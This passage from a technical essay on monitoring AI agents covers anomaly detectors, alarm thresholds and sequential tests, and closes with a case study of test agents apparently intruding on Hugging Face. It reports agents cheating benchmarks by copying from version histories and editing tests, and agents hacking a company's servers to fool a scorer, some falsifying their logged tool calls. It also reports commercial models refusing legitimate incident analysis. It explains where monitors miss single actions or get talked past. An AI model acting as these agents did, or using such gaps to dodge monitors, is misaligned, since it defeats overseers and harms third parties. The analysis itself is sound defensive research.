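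Dang designed Praetor for agents with one narrow job. His customer-service agent had 15 tools, but on average only 1.8 were permitted as the next step. On a benchmark of simulated attacks, 2.2% of attacks on three such structured workflows succeeded against Praetor, compared with 12.8% against Aegis, a firewall that checks each call separately. Across all five scenarios, which included less structured work, 5.6% of attacks succeeded against Praetor. The firewall caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail, a per-task rate that isn't directly comparable with a false-alarm rate per call.

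In another test, Dang created 1,000 attacks by attaching data thefts to the beginnings of normal runs. Only 14 followed a permitted sequence, and the limits on parameters stopped all 14. With so few cases, the confidence interval for the share of attacks that get past these limits extends to 23%, so this is weak evidence that the limits are hard to pass. Replacing words with synonyms got past the limits on text in 18% of attempts, and Dang concludes that the defence ultimately depends on exact matching of sensitive parameters.

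The approach also requires someone to check that the recorded runs are harmless, since an attack among them would become a permitted sequence. A person can later approve a blocked call, and the next update adds it to the map. This makes Praetor practical for an agent whose work changes slowly, but a coding agent would give its reviewers many blocked calls to check.

### Trajectory Guard: comparing the run with the task

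An observer who has the written task can check whether the agent's steps fit it. Trajectory Guard, which Advani (2026) presents in *Trajectory Guard*, is a small neural network with two parts. One part converts the task into a vector of 128 numbers. The other reads the steps in order, converts them into a second vector of the same length, and tries to reconstruct the steps from it. Training minimises

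loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive loss is low if the task's vector is closer, by at least a set margin, to the vector of its own trajectory than to those of other trajectories. It measures whether the steps suit the task. The reconstruction loss, computed as in an autoencoder, measures whether the steps form a normal sequence.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 good trajectories from two collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. Advani then used GPT-5 to create test anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into other good trajectories. For example, GPT-5 added a search for new applications to a trajectory in which a customer was changing a phone contract.

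The network reached an F1 of 0.92 on held-out validation data. It reached 0.82 when Advani trained it with only the contrastive loss and 0.75 with only the reconstruction loss. An observer who doesn't know the task could use only the reconstruction loss, so 0.75 is the relevant figure for the running example. Knowing the task made a large difference here, even though the anomalies were fairly crude.

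The simpler methods failed. An isolation forest, applied to the average embedding of a trajectory's steps, had a precision of 0.43 on a test where about 46% of the trajectories were anomalous, so flagging trajectories at random would have been at least as precise. Averaging dilutes one bad step among many good ones, just as an average likelihood can hide a few uploads.

Advani also tested the network on RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and on Who&When, a collection of failures by groups of agents. It caught 86% of the anomalous runs in RAS-Eval and 92% in Who&When. However, neither test set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged every run from an unfamiliar source would have scored 100%. These results are therefore little evidence that the network recognises real failures.

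The detector takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, about 17 times faster than the fastest language-model judge Advani tried. But it does worse on longer runs, because the network has to compress every run into 128 numbers, regardless of length. F1 was 0.96 for runs of 2 to 5 steps and 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. The average run in the running example has 25 calls.

### TrajAD: learning from altered runs

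*TrajAD* uses the task instruction, the agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Its training data come from about 34,000 good trajectories in five fields, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. *TrajAD* inserts an error at one step, usually in the middle, and has a language model continue the run from there. The errors are of three kinds: the agent fails because of bad reasoning or a wrong call, wastes steps on loops and detours, or continues when the task is already finished or has become impossible. The second kind would include an agent stuck in a loop, to which some density models assign the highest possible likelihood.

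The final data set pairs each altered run with its original, giving 63,484 runs in total. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labeled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labeled location in 94.5%. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to decide whether a run contains an error and, if so, where it begins.

Training raised the model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and altered runs, from 70% to 82%. The gain in locating errors was much larger. The trained model identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 54% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 10%. The description was necessary because models could often guess the right step without identifying what was wrong with it.

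In a further test, the researchers trained the model without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on such tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83%, almost the same as the 84% it reached when trained with them, although it located the errors less often (38% against 53%). The model can evidently judge a kind of task it hasn't seen. But the same procedure produced the errors in both the training and test data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can recognise a new kind of error.

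### What synthetic anomalies leave untested

The table compares the main results. The false-alarm rates for TraceAegis and Trajectory Guard are calculations from the published precision and recall.

| Detector and test | Needs the task? | Anomalies in the test | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, clinic | No | 300 synthetic traces | 96% | About 3% of normal traces |
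| Liu and colleagues, purchasing | No | 300 synthetic traces | 93% | About 7% of normal traces |
| Dang, structured workflows | No | Simulated attacks | All but 2.2% failed | 2.0% of harmless tasks failed |
| Advani, Galileo | Yes | 248 runs altered by GPT-5 | 86% | About 10% of good runs |
| Advani, AgentAlign | Yes | 588 runs altered by GPT-5 | 93% | About 4% of good runs |
| *TrajAD* | Yes | About 3,200 altered runs | 82% | Not stated |

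If the precision and recall in *TrajAD* refer to the altered runs, about one good run in six raised an alarm. If they are averages over both classes, about one verdict in six was wrong. If real anomalies are rare, most alarms could be false even at the lower rates in the table.

People or language models deliberately created every anomaly in the table, and the company's testers deliberately created those in their exercise with TraceAegis. The results therefore show how well the detectors find problems that somebody thought of. None of the tests includes misbehaviour that an agent developed without prompting, or an agent that knows about the detector and tries to look normal.

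A detector may also learn traces of the editing. In *TrajAD*, a language model rewrote the end of each altered run but not the end of its good counterpart, so a detector could tell the two apart by style. In Advani's examples, the inserted steps make the altered runs longer. Neither source reports a test that would rule this out, such as having a language model rewrite the end of good runs without adding an error.

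The reported false-alarm rates are probably too low as well, because the normal runs in each test came from the same source as those used for training. None of the tests included an owner giving an agent a new kind of legitimate work, such as a coding agent's first database migration. A detector that compares runs with past behaviour would probably flag such work, and an observer who doesn't know about the new assignment can't easily dismiss the alarm.

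### Distinctive instead of rare

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of agents and looks for actions that one group performs much more often than the others, however common those actions are within the group. On one benchmark, cheating made up 17% of an agent's actions. A detector trained on that agent's own log would have classed cheating as normal, but the comparison revealed it because other agents cheated less.

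Zhong and colleagues call this "unsupervised monitoring". The tool doesn't decide whether an action is bad. It selects distinctive actions, and a person then judges them. The steps are as follows:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its apparent reason. The instructions tell it to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions. For example, a command that displays part of a particular file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic".
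2. An embedding model converts each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE arranges the vectors on a flat map, with similar summaries close together. It uses extra copies of actions from the smaller groups, so that the largest group doesn't determine the layout.
4. A kernel density estimate for each group measures how concentrated its actions are at every point on the map.
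5. The tool subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review.

The last step uses the formula

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 ÷ (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p)

where p is a point on the map, f_g is the density of group g, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over every other group h. Suppose that three groups have densities of 0.30, 0.04 and 0.02 at some point. The difference is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27 for the first group and 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12 for the second. The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue, and a reviewer can click on any point in a red area to read the original action.

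The tool can also produce a list in a suggested order of review. It gives each action the score

w(Δ) × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight w is between 0.1 and 1 where the group is overrepresented, and between 0 and 0.1 elsewhere. The distance keeps the list from filling with near-identical actions.

Because Hodoscope subtracts rather than divides, it gives a small score to an action that one group performs rarely and the others never perform. A likelihood ratio would give the same action an enormous score. Suppose that running the tests makes up 10% of one group's actions and 5% of another's, while uploading files makes up 0.1% of the first group's actions and none of the second's. If both behaviours cover equal areas of the map, the difference for running the tests is 50 times as large. Subtraction is therefore reasonable for learning a group's habits in ten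 minutes, but not for finding a single theft.

### The flaw in Commit0 and two known exploits

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections totaling more than 63,000 actions. The first came from Commit0, a benchmark that removes the code from a software library and asks an agent to rewrite it. The benchmark's designers had left the project's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 language models, they saw a distinctive cluster of actions that searched the history in the map for MiniMax-M2.5. They read a few of these actions and discovered the copying.

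After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which makes sense if it now had to write the code itself. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had only 16 tasks. A 12.5-point drop would then be two tasks, so chance could explain some of the smaller losses. Chance is a less plausible explanation for MiniMax-M2.5's loss of five tasks and nearly fourfold increase in running time.

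The second collection came from ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's behavior on these tasks with its behavior on the original, solvable versions. They found several forms of cheating, such as editing the tests and adding special cases to the code just to satisfy a test. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating looked like there.

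The third involved a known flaw in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs. In its first evaluation, the model iQuest-Coder-V1 could see later versions of the code, including the correct fixes. Comparing it with four other models revealed a cluster of commands that searched the version history. These commands made up only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions, or 2.0%.

For each discovery, the researchers spent less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions. The copying in Commit0 and SWE-bench was not planted, unlike the anomalies in the earlier table. This makes Hodoscope's results the most convincing evidence so far that an observer can find misbehaviour without first describing it.

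### How much reviewing it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort by counting how many actions a reviewer would read from the suggested list before reaching the first confirmed case. They used simple rules to define a confirmed case. In ImpossibleBench, for example, any edit to a test file counted. They repeated the calculation ten times on random halves of the data, and also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the average position of the first confirmed case.

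| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without using density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a confirmed case within about four actions on every benchmark, while random review took 6 to 23 times as many. Comparing groups made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, starting with the densest areas of the agent's own behaviour worked almost as well, presumably because the agent searched the history often and in much the same way each time. Even on ImpossibleBench, the number of actions reviewed before reaching a confirmed case without the comparison varied greatly between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 72.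 Comparing groups therefore plausibly helps, but the evidence comes mostly from one benchmark.

Summaries helped most on SWE-bench, probably because without them the details of each project separated actions that had the same purpose. Language models from 2024 gave similar results to newer ones, and even with the newer models, analyzing 11,855 actions cost only about $35.

The researchers used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to learn the clusters of the other groups and then rank actions by how badly they fitted these clusters. It did worse, even though they chose its settings knowing the right answers. HDBSCAN can find actions that are unusual for the other groups, but it doesn't distinguish isolated oddities from a pattern that one group repeats.

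The positions in the table apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, a reviewer who suspects no particular model would have 15 lists to check. Reading the first four actions on each would mean reading 60 actions, which still saves work, but less than the table implies. The reviewer must also recognise a confirmed case when reading it, which the rules did automatically.

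### What does not stand out

Behaviour that is equally common in every group doesn't stand out. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied from the history equally often, the densities would have cancelled and the map would have shown no difference there. The copying was visible because MiniMax-M2.5 did it more than most, although other models apparently did it too. Agents built on the same language model, or trained in similar ways, may well share their worst behaviour. An observer can then still start with the densest areas, but this can be slow, as the ImpossibleBench results show.

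Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that a behaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The payroll call is a single action, so Hodoscope would almost certainly miss it. The summary would make the call even harder to detect, because the language model is instructed to leave out file paths. "Opened the payroll folder" would probably become "Listed the contents of a directory", like thousands of other calls. An observer who cares about confidential data could change the instructions to keep the type of data, for example, but would have to know beforehand which details matter.

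Hodoscope doesn't need to know the goal of each run, but its comparisons make sense only if the groups do similar work. In the experiments, the groups worked on the same benchmark or on two versions of the same tasks. If one company's agent repairs software and another's writes marketing emails, the map will mostly show the difference between the two jobs. The observer of the coding agent could compare runs from before and after its language model was upgraded, as long as the agent's assignments stayed roughly the same. Without the prompts, the observer would have to ask the owner whether they did.

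A distinctive action can also be harmless, since one model may prefer a different way of finding bugs. Zhong and colleagues let the reviewer decide whether an action is harmful, and they see it as an advantage that the tool makes no assumptions about what counts as misbehaviour.

### Language models as judges of novelty

An observer could also show each action to a language model and ask whether the action is suspicious. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a command that searched the version history in an iQuest run. The model called it "a routine investigation step". When they repeated the question with a description of the known exploit, the model identified the command as a problem.

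The experiment tested one action and one model, so it shows that such a miss can happen but not how often. A person who saw nothing else might have given the same first answer, since programmers often search version histories and the command was cheating only because this history contained the solution. In the terms used for goal recognition, "investigate the fault" explained the command well, and nothing pointed the judge to "copy the answer" until someone suggested it.

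Judges do much better when a step is visibly out of place. Advani found that Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95 on the trajectories that GPT-5 had altered, slightly above Trajectory Guard's 0.92. Gemini was given the written task, and the inserted steps were meant to be illogical in context. A judge's high score on such a test is therefore not evidence that it will recognise a new form of misbehaviour whose steps all look competent.

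Zhong and colleagues also tried to improve judges by adding to their instructions six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had found on ImpossibleBench. The original instructions already told the judges to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests. The table shows AUROC and the share of cheating runs that each judge caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
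|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.91 | 0.91 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.97 | 0.93 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges but made the strongest one considerably worse. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on the listed patterns and relied less on its own reasoning. They didn't vary the number or choice of examples, so a different selection might have hurt it less. Still, an observer who adds each new trick to a judge's instructions should check that the judge still catches unlisted tricks.

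## Setting the threshold: false alarms against missed novelty

The best judge Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% of the cheating runs, at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the honest ones. Whether that threshold is good depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how rare cheating is.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an action is of the kind sought. An alarm on an ordinary action costs C_false, for example in an engineer's time. If the action is of the kind sought, staying silent costs C_miss more than raising an alarm would have. The expected cost of an alarm is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. An alarm is the cheaper choice when

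p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a wasted check costs $5 and a miss costs $495, it is 1%.

C_miss is the average cost of missing a novel action. It is hard to estimate because most novel actions do no harm, so the observer has to guess both the fraction that are harmful and the average cost of a harmful one. If 1 novel action in 50 is harmful and each of those costs the company about $25,000, a miss costs $500 on average.

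The rule also depends on p being accurate. For the payroll call, the probability of the catch-all ranged from 0.25% to 56%, depending on where the observer got its likelihood. With a threshold of 1%, the observer would ignore the call at the low end of that range and raise an alarm at the high end, so the decision depends far more on the guessed likelihood than on how carefully false alarms were weighed against missed novelty.

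We can calculate the damage from a wrong probability when we know the true frequency. In the example of calibration by hidden classes, the recogniser assigned some runs a 60% probability of being new, but the corrected figure was 1.6%. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 10%. An observer who trusts the 60% figure raises an alarm, with an expected loss of 0.98 × C_false. The expected loss from staying silent would have been 0.14 × C_false, about a seventh as much.

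If the recogniser overestimates every probability in the same way, the ranking is still right and an observer can correct the error by moving the threshold. But if it overestimates probabilities for database work and underestimates them for file uploads, no single threshold is right for both.

### Base rates

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are the kind a detector is meant to catch. The detector catches 99% of such actions and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. That is better than any detector of agent actions described so far, yet it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day for about ten correct ones. At one minute per alarm, checking them takes 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days.

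Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help, because it would catch one more novel action every ten days. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about ten false alarms a day, so about half of all alarms would be correct if detection stayed at 99%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that left ten records each. Even a detector that caught all 20 records would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. He concluded that an intrusion detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does.

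If ten actions in a million are sought, the odds that a given action is sought start at about 1 to 100,000. By Bayes' rule, an observation must be about 1,000 times as probable for a sought action as for an ordinary one to raise the probability to a threshold of 1%. The novelty of the payroll folder could multiply the odds by 830 at most, so novelty at that level of description could never justify an alarm by itself.

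A stricter threshold also makes a detector miss more of the actions it is looking for. The table assumes that the scores for ordinary and sought actions follow bell-shaped distributions of the same width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the strong detector catches 99% of sought actions, and the weaker one, which has an AUROC of 0.98, catches 75%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Hits out of 10, strong detector | Hits out of 10, weaker detector |
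|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 wasted checks, the strong detector works best at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 wasted checks, the best of these rates is 0.1%, even though it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. The weaker detector misses nine out of ten novel actions at the strictest rate, although its benchmark results would look excellent.

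### How false alarms accumulate

A rate that sounds negligible for one action may not be negligible for a whole run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in a trajectory of 200 actions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

If the observer's false-alarm rate is 0.1% per action, the chance of at least one false alarm in the coding agent's average run of 25 calls is 2.5%. To keep that chance at 1% over 200 actions, the observer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per action.

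The formula treats false alarms as independent. In practice, an agent that does one odd but legitimate thing will often do several in a row, so the alarms cluster in fewer trajectories. The average number of false alarms stays the same, and the chance of at least one in a trajectory can't exceed 200 × 0.1%, or 20%. Because alarms cluster, it makes sense to combine all alarms from one trajectory into a single case for review.

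The chance of detecting an attack also grows with the number of actions it takes. If a detector catches 30% of the actions in a theft, and the theft takes five actions, the detector has an 83% chance of catching at least one, again assuming independence. It gets only one chance to catch a single action, such as opening a payroll folder.

### Conformal p-values

To set a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the observer needs to know how high the scores of ordinary actions go. Fitting a curve to them is risky because the curve is least reliable at the extremes. Conformal p-values use only ranks. The observer sets aside n reference actions that did not help to train the detector, scores them, and compares the new score with theirs:

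p-value = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

If the new action comes from the same process as the n reference actions, and all n + 1 actions are exchangeable, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the n + 1 scores. The chance that it is among the top 1% is therefore at most 1%. This holds for any scoring method, even one that is bad at detecting novel actions.

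If 2 of 400 reference trajectories score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 3 ÷ 401, or 0.7%. The smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), here 0.25%, however bizarre the new trajectory is. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires at least 99,999 reference actions. The log in the running example has 10,000 calls, so an observer who raises an alarm only when a new call outscores all of them should still expect a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, or 100 false alarms a day at a million calls a day. Calls within one run are not exchangeable, so a careful observer would rank whole trajectories instead, and the log has only 400 of those.

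The guarantee is an average over all the reference logs the observer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate with any particular log may be higher than intended. With 99,999 reference actions and an alarm for any score above the highest of theirs, there is a 5% chance that the real rate is more than three times the intended one. The excess doesn't average out over time, because the observer compares every new action with the same log. With a million reference actions and an alarm for any score above the tenth-highest, the real rate would usually be much closer to the intended one.

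No comparable guarantee holds for detection. A detector that assigned scores at random would have a valid false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 but would catch only 1 theft in 100,000. The theorems on learning from normal data alone rule out a general guarantee against misses, so an observer can estimate the miss rate only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone can supply as test cases. An unnoticed theft in the reference log can also cause misses. If it has the highest score in the log and the observer flags only actions that score higher, every less extreme theft will pass.

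### Tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring

A significance test at the 1% level has a 1% chance of a false alarm if the observer runs it once. The chance is much higher if the observer recalculates an ordinary test after every action and raises an alarm as soon as the p-value falls below 1%, and it approaches certainty as the run gets longer.

Sequential tests avoid this by treating evidence as winnings in a fair game. The observer starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each action before seeing it. The bets must be fair, so that the capital doesn't grow on average while the agent behaves normally. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α to α. An observer who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, no matter how long it lasts or how often they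 look.

The observer can construct a fair bet by multiplying the capital by the ratio of each action's probability under an alternative model to its probability under the normal one. Suppose that 0.1% of calls are normally uploads and that the observer bets on a rate of 2%. Each upload multiplies the capital by 20, and every other call multiplies it by 0.981. The run with 97 reads and 3 uploads, which scored as almost perfectly typical on the typicality test, ends with a capital of about 1,240 and triggers the alarm. A run with only two uploads among its 100 calls triggers it only if the second upload comes within the first 74 calls, because every other call reduces the capital.

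The observer had to think of uploads beforehand to make that bet. A conformal test martingale uses a less specific bet, that the conformal p-values will be small. For example, the observer might multiply the capital by 0.5 ÷ √(p-value), which is 50 for a p-value of 0.0001 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1. The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent, so the observer breaks ties at random and adds each action to the reference set after scoring it.

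Both versions lose capital while nothing unusual happens. After 1,000 ordinary calls, the observer who bets on uploads has less than a hundred-millionth of the original capital, so a change at that point would take a long time to detect. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the capital of all the bets. The guarantee is then about the average time until a false alarm, which is at least 100,000 actions if the observer raises an alarm when the total reaches 100,000. In the example, three uploads in quick succession are enough to reach that total.

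Sequential tests are good at detecting a lasting change but much worse at stopping a single act. If the agent begins to upload at a rate of 2%, the capital takes roughly 110 calls on average to grow from 1 to 100, while a theft may take only three calls.

### When the agent is updated

A new language model, a new tool or a rewritten prompt can make nearly everything an agent does look new. Suppose the observer sets the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, but after an update 1% of ordinary calls exceed the threshold. At a million calls a day, false alarms rise from 10 a day to 10,000. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this, because an update breaks exchangeability. The alarms are correct in the sense that the process did change, but the observer already knew about the change.

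Collecting a new reference log of 99,999 calls takes under three hours at a million calls a day. An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day needs 100 days, and its owner may well update it again before then. Until the log is complete, the observer has to accept a higher false-alarm rate or do without the guarantee.

If the updated agent has a bad habit from its first day, the new log includes that habit in the reference, and it never raises an alarm. Automatic log updates create a similar risk, because an agent that changes slowly enough can shift the reference along with it. It is safer for the owner to run the new version on past tasks before releasing it. A reviewer can then compare the two versions with a tool such as Hodoscope and check each cluster of changed behaviour once, which takes far less work than reviewing 10,000 separate calls.

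*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes conformal martingales that reweight the reference data to adapt to mild shifts in a system's inputs. They raise an alarm only when inputs fall far outside the earlier range or the relation between inputs and outputs changes. This would help avoid false alarms if a coding agent received more database tasks than before but handled each one in the usual way. However, the observer has to see the inputs to distinguish these cases, and the observer in the running example can't see the agent's most important input, its prompt.

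### Choosing a response

An alarm doesn't have to stop the agent. Cheaper responses justify lower thresholds, so an observer can use several responses at once, each with its own threshold. The costs below are invented and assume that an action of the kind the observer is looking for causes an average loss of $100,000 if nobody responds. The last column gives the probability of such an action above which each response is worth more than the one in the row above it. Logging is compared with doing nothing.

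| Response | Cost per alarm | Share of the loss it prevents | Worthwhile above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the action for later study | $0.01 | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Ask for an explanation | $1 | 20% | 0.007% |
| Send it to a human | $10 | 50% | 0.03% |
| Pause the agent until a human has looked | $200 | 90% | 0.5% |

Each threshold is the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. The threshold for pausing the agent, rather than having a human review it without a pause, is $190 ÷ $40,000, or about 0.5%. After the payroll call, "collect staff records" had a probability of about 0.025%, so the observer should ask for an explanation. After the agent also opened the folders with bank details and home addresses, that goal was three times as probable as "fix the failing tests", which is far above the threshold for a pause, but by then the agent had already read the files.

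Logging prevents little by itself, but it makes later investigation possible, provided that the agent can't alter the log. Asking the agent to explain an action is most useful when the observer can check the answer, for example by confirming with the owner that a salary script needs repair. An agent with a hidden purpose can invent an explanation, and the question also alerts it to the monitoring. A human reviewer may take hours, which is too long if the next action is irreversible. Pausing the agent gives the reviewer that time, but frequent unnecessary pauses make the agent useless, and its owner will probably start approving everything or switch the detector off.

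### A fixed number of reviews

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, so they can't freely choose how to trade false alarms against misses. If they can check 100 cases a day out of a million actions, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01%. The observer can set today's threshold at yesterday's 100th-highest score. This only requires the scores to rank actions well, so badly calibrated probabilities do less damage than when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

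The budget still implies how bad a miss is relative to a review, even if nobody has considered it. With the strong detector and a threshold at 0.01%, an action that only just triggers an alarm has about a 0.65% chance of being the kind sought. That threshold is right if a miss is about 150 times as bad as having to do one more review, but if a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the team is too small to review as many actions as it should.

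Reviewing alarms reveals the false ones but not the misses. If ten of the 100 daily reviews went to randomly chosen actions, reviewers would find a miss only about once every 150 years, because fewer than two remain among a million actions. Planting staged misbehaviour is quicker, but someone has to think of it first.

Automatic triage reduces the number of alarms that people must review. Suppose a first detector raises the original 10,000 false alarms, and a language model then dismisses 99% of those and 10% of the hits. The reviewers get about 100 false alarms and nine hits, slightly better than the strong detector alone at the same workload. This works only if the detector and the language model make different mistakes. If a theft resembles routine work closely enough that the detector misses it, the language model may miss it too.

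### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, used this kind of triage when it detected an intrusion in July 2026. Its staff could see actions on their own systems but did not know who was taking them, which model the intruder used or what the intruder wanted. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes language models sorting through security records to separate real signals from daily noise. Several signals together revealed the intrusion.

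The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alarm, but detection and response together took at most about two and a half days. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the breach of Hugging Face's production systems began on Saturday, 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off access on Monday, 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later and more detailed account, reports that several security layers produced signals during the attack. The company's systems rated their severity too low, and nobody combined them while the attack was running. That fits the disclosure if the signals were combined late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

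There was probably enough evidence to detect the intruder. noze reports about 17,600 actions in total, though some came before the intruder reached Hugging Face. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that many ordinary actions would produce about 18 alarms. If even 1 in 20 of the intruder's actions had scored as unusual, there would have been almost 900. A sequential test would have reached any reasonable threshold early, but someone would still have had to respond on a weekend.

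Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The filters, too, had to classify suspicious commands without information about the goal behind them, and they raised a false alarm. The company used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

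The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI knew what task it had given them, but this did not lead it to respond earlier. According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, they took the affected service offline, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. A further alert came on 19 July. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face until the next day, a week after the attack had ended. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

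OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June in detail. One plausible reason is that strange network activity seems normal in a test of hacking skills, so staff who knew the assigned goal had an innocent explanation for it. Under the cost rule, the staff had a true alarm and chose too weak a response. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes, which would help when alerts are slow but not when people explain them away.

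Establishing the motive took much longer than detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) appeared on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. In the passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face infers that the agent expected to find the benchmark's reference solutions on the company's servers and was trying to cheat. According to noze, the intruder had opened five datasets of solutions, which fits this explanation well.

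A month later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on the agents' reasoning, reached a somewhat different conclusion. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. These agents had already worked out the required answers, but believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on this check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and stealing answers was less important.

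Both accounts describe cheating, and both goals would lead an intruder to look for files about the benchmark. Hugging Face could hardly have told the two goals apart from its log of actions, and anyone listing possible goals would have been unlikely to include "find out how a scorer works". Hugging Face didn't need to know the goal to cut off access and replace stolen credentials, but knowing it would have helped in deciding which data to check first and judging whether the intruder was likely to return.

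The transcripts are imperfect evidence. Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, a small part of the activity was missing, and they could not question the main model involved. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls. The cases the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better-hidden cases.

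The incident also shows that a sudden change in agents' behaviour may not come from an update. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were already active on the shared message board when the attack began, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. An observer who saw hundreds of agents change on the same day might reasonably have assumed that someone had installed a new version.
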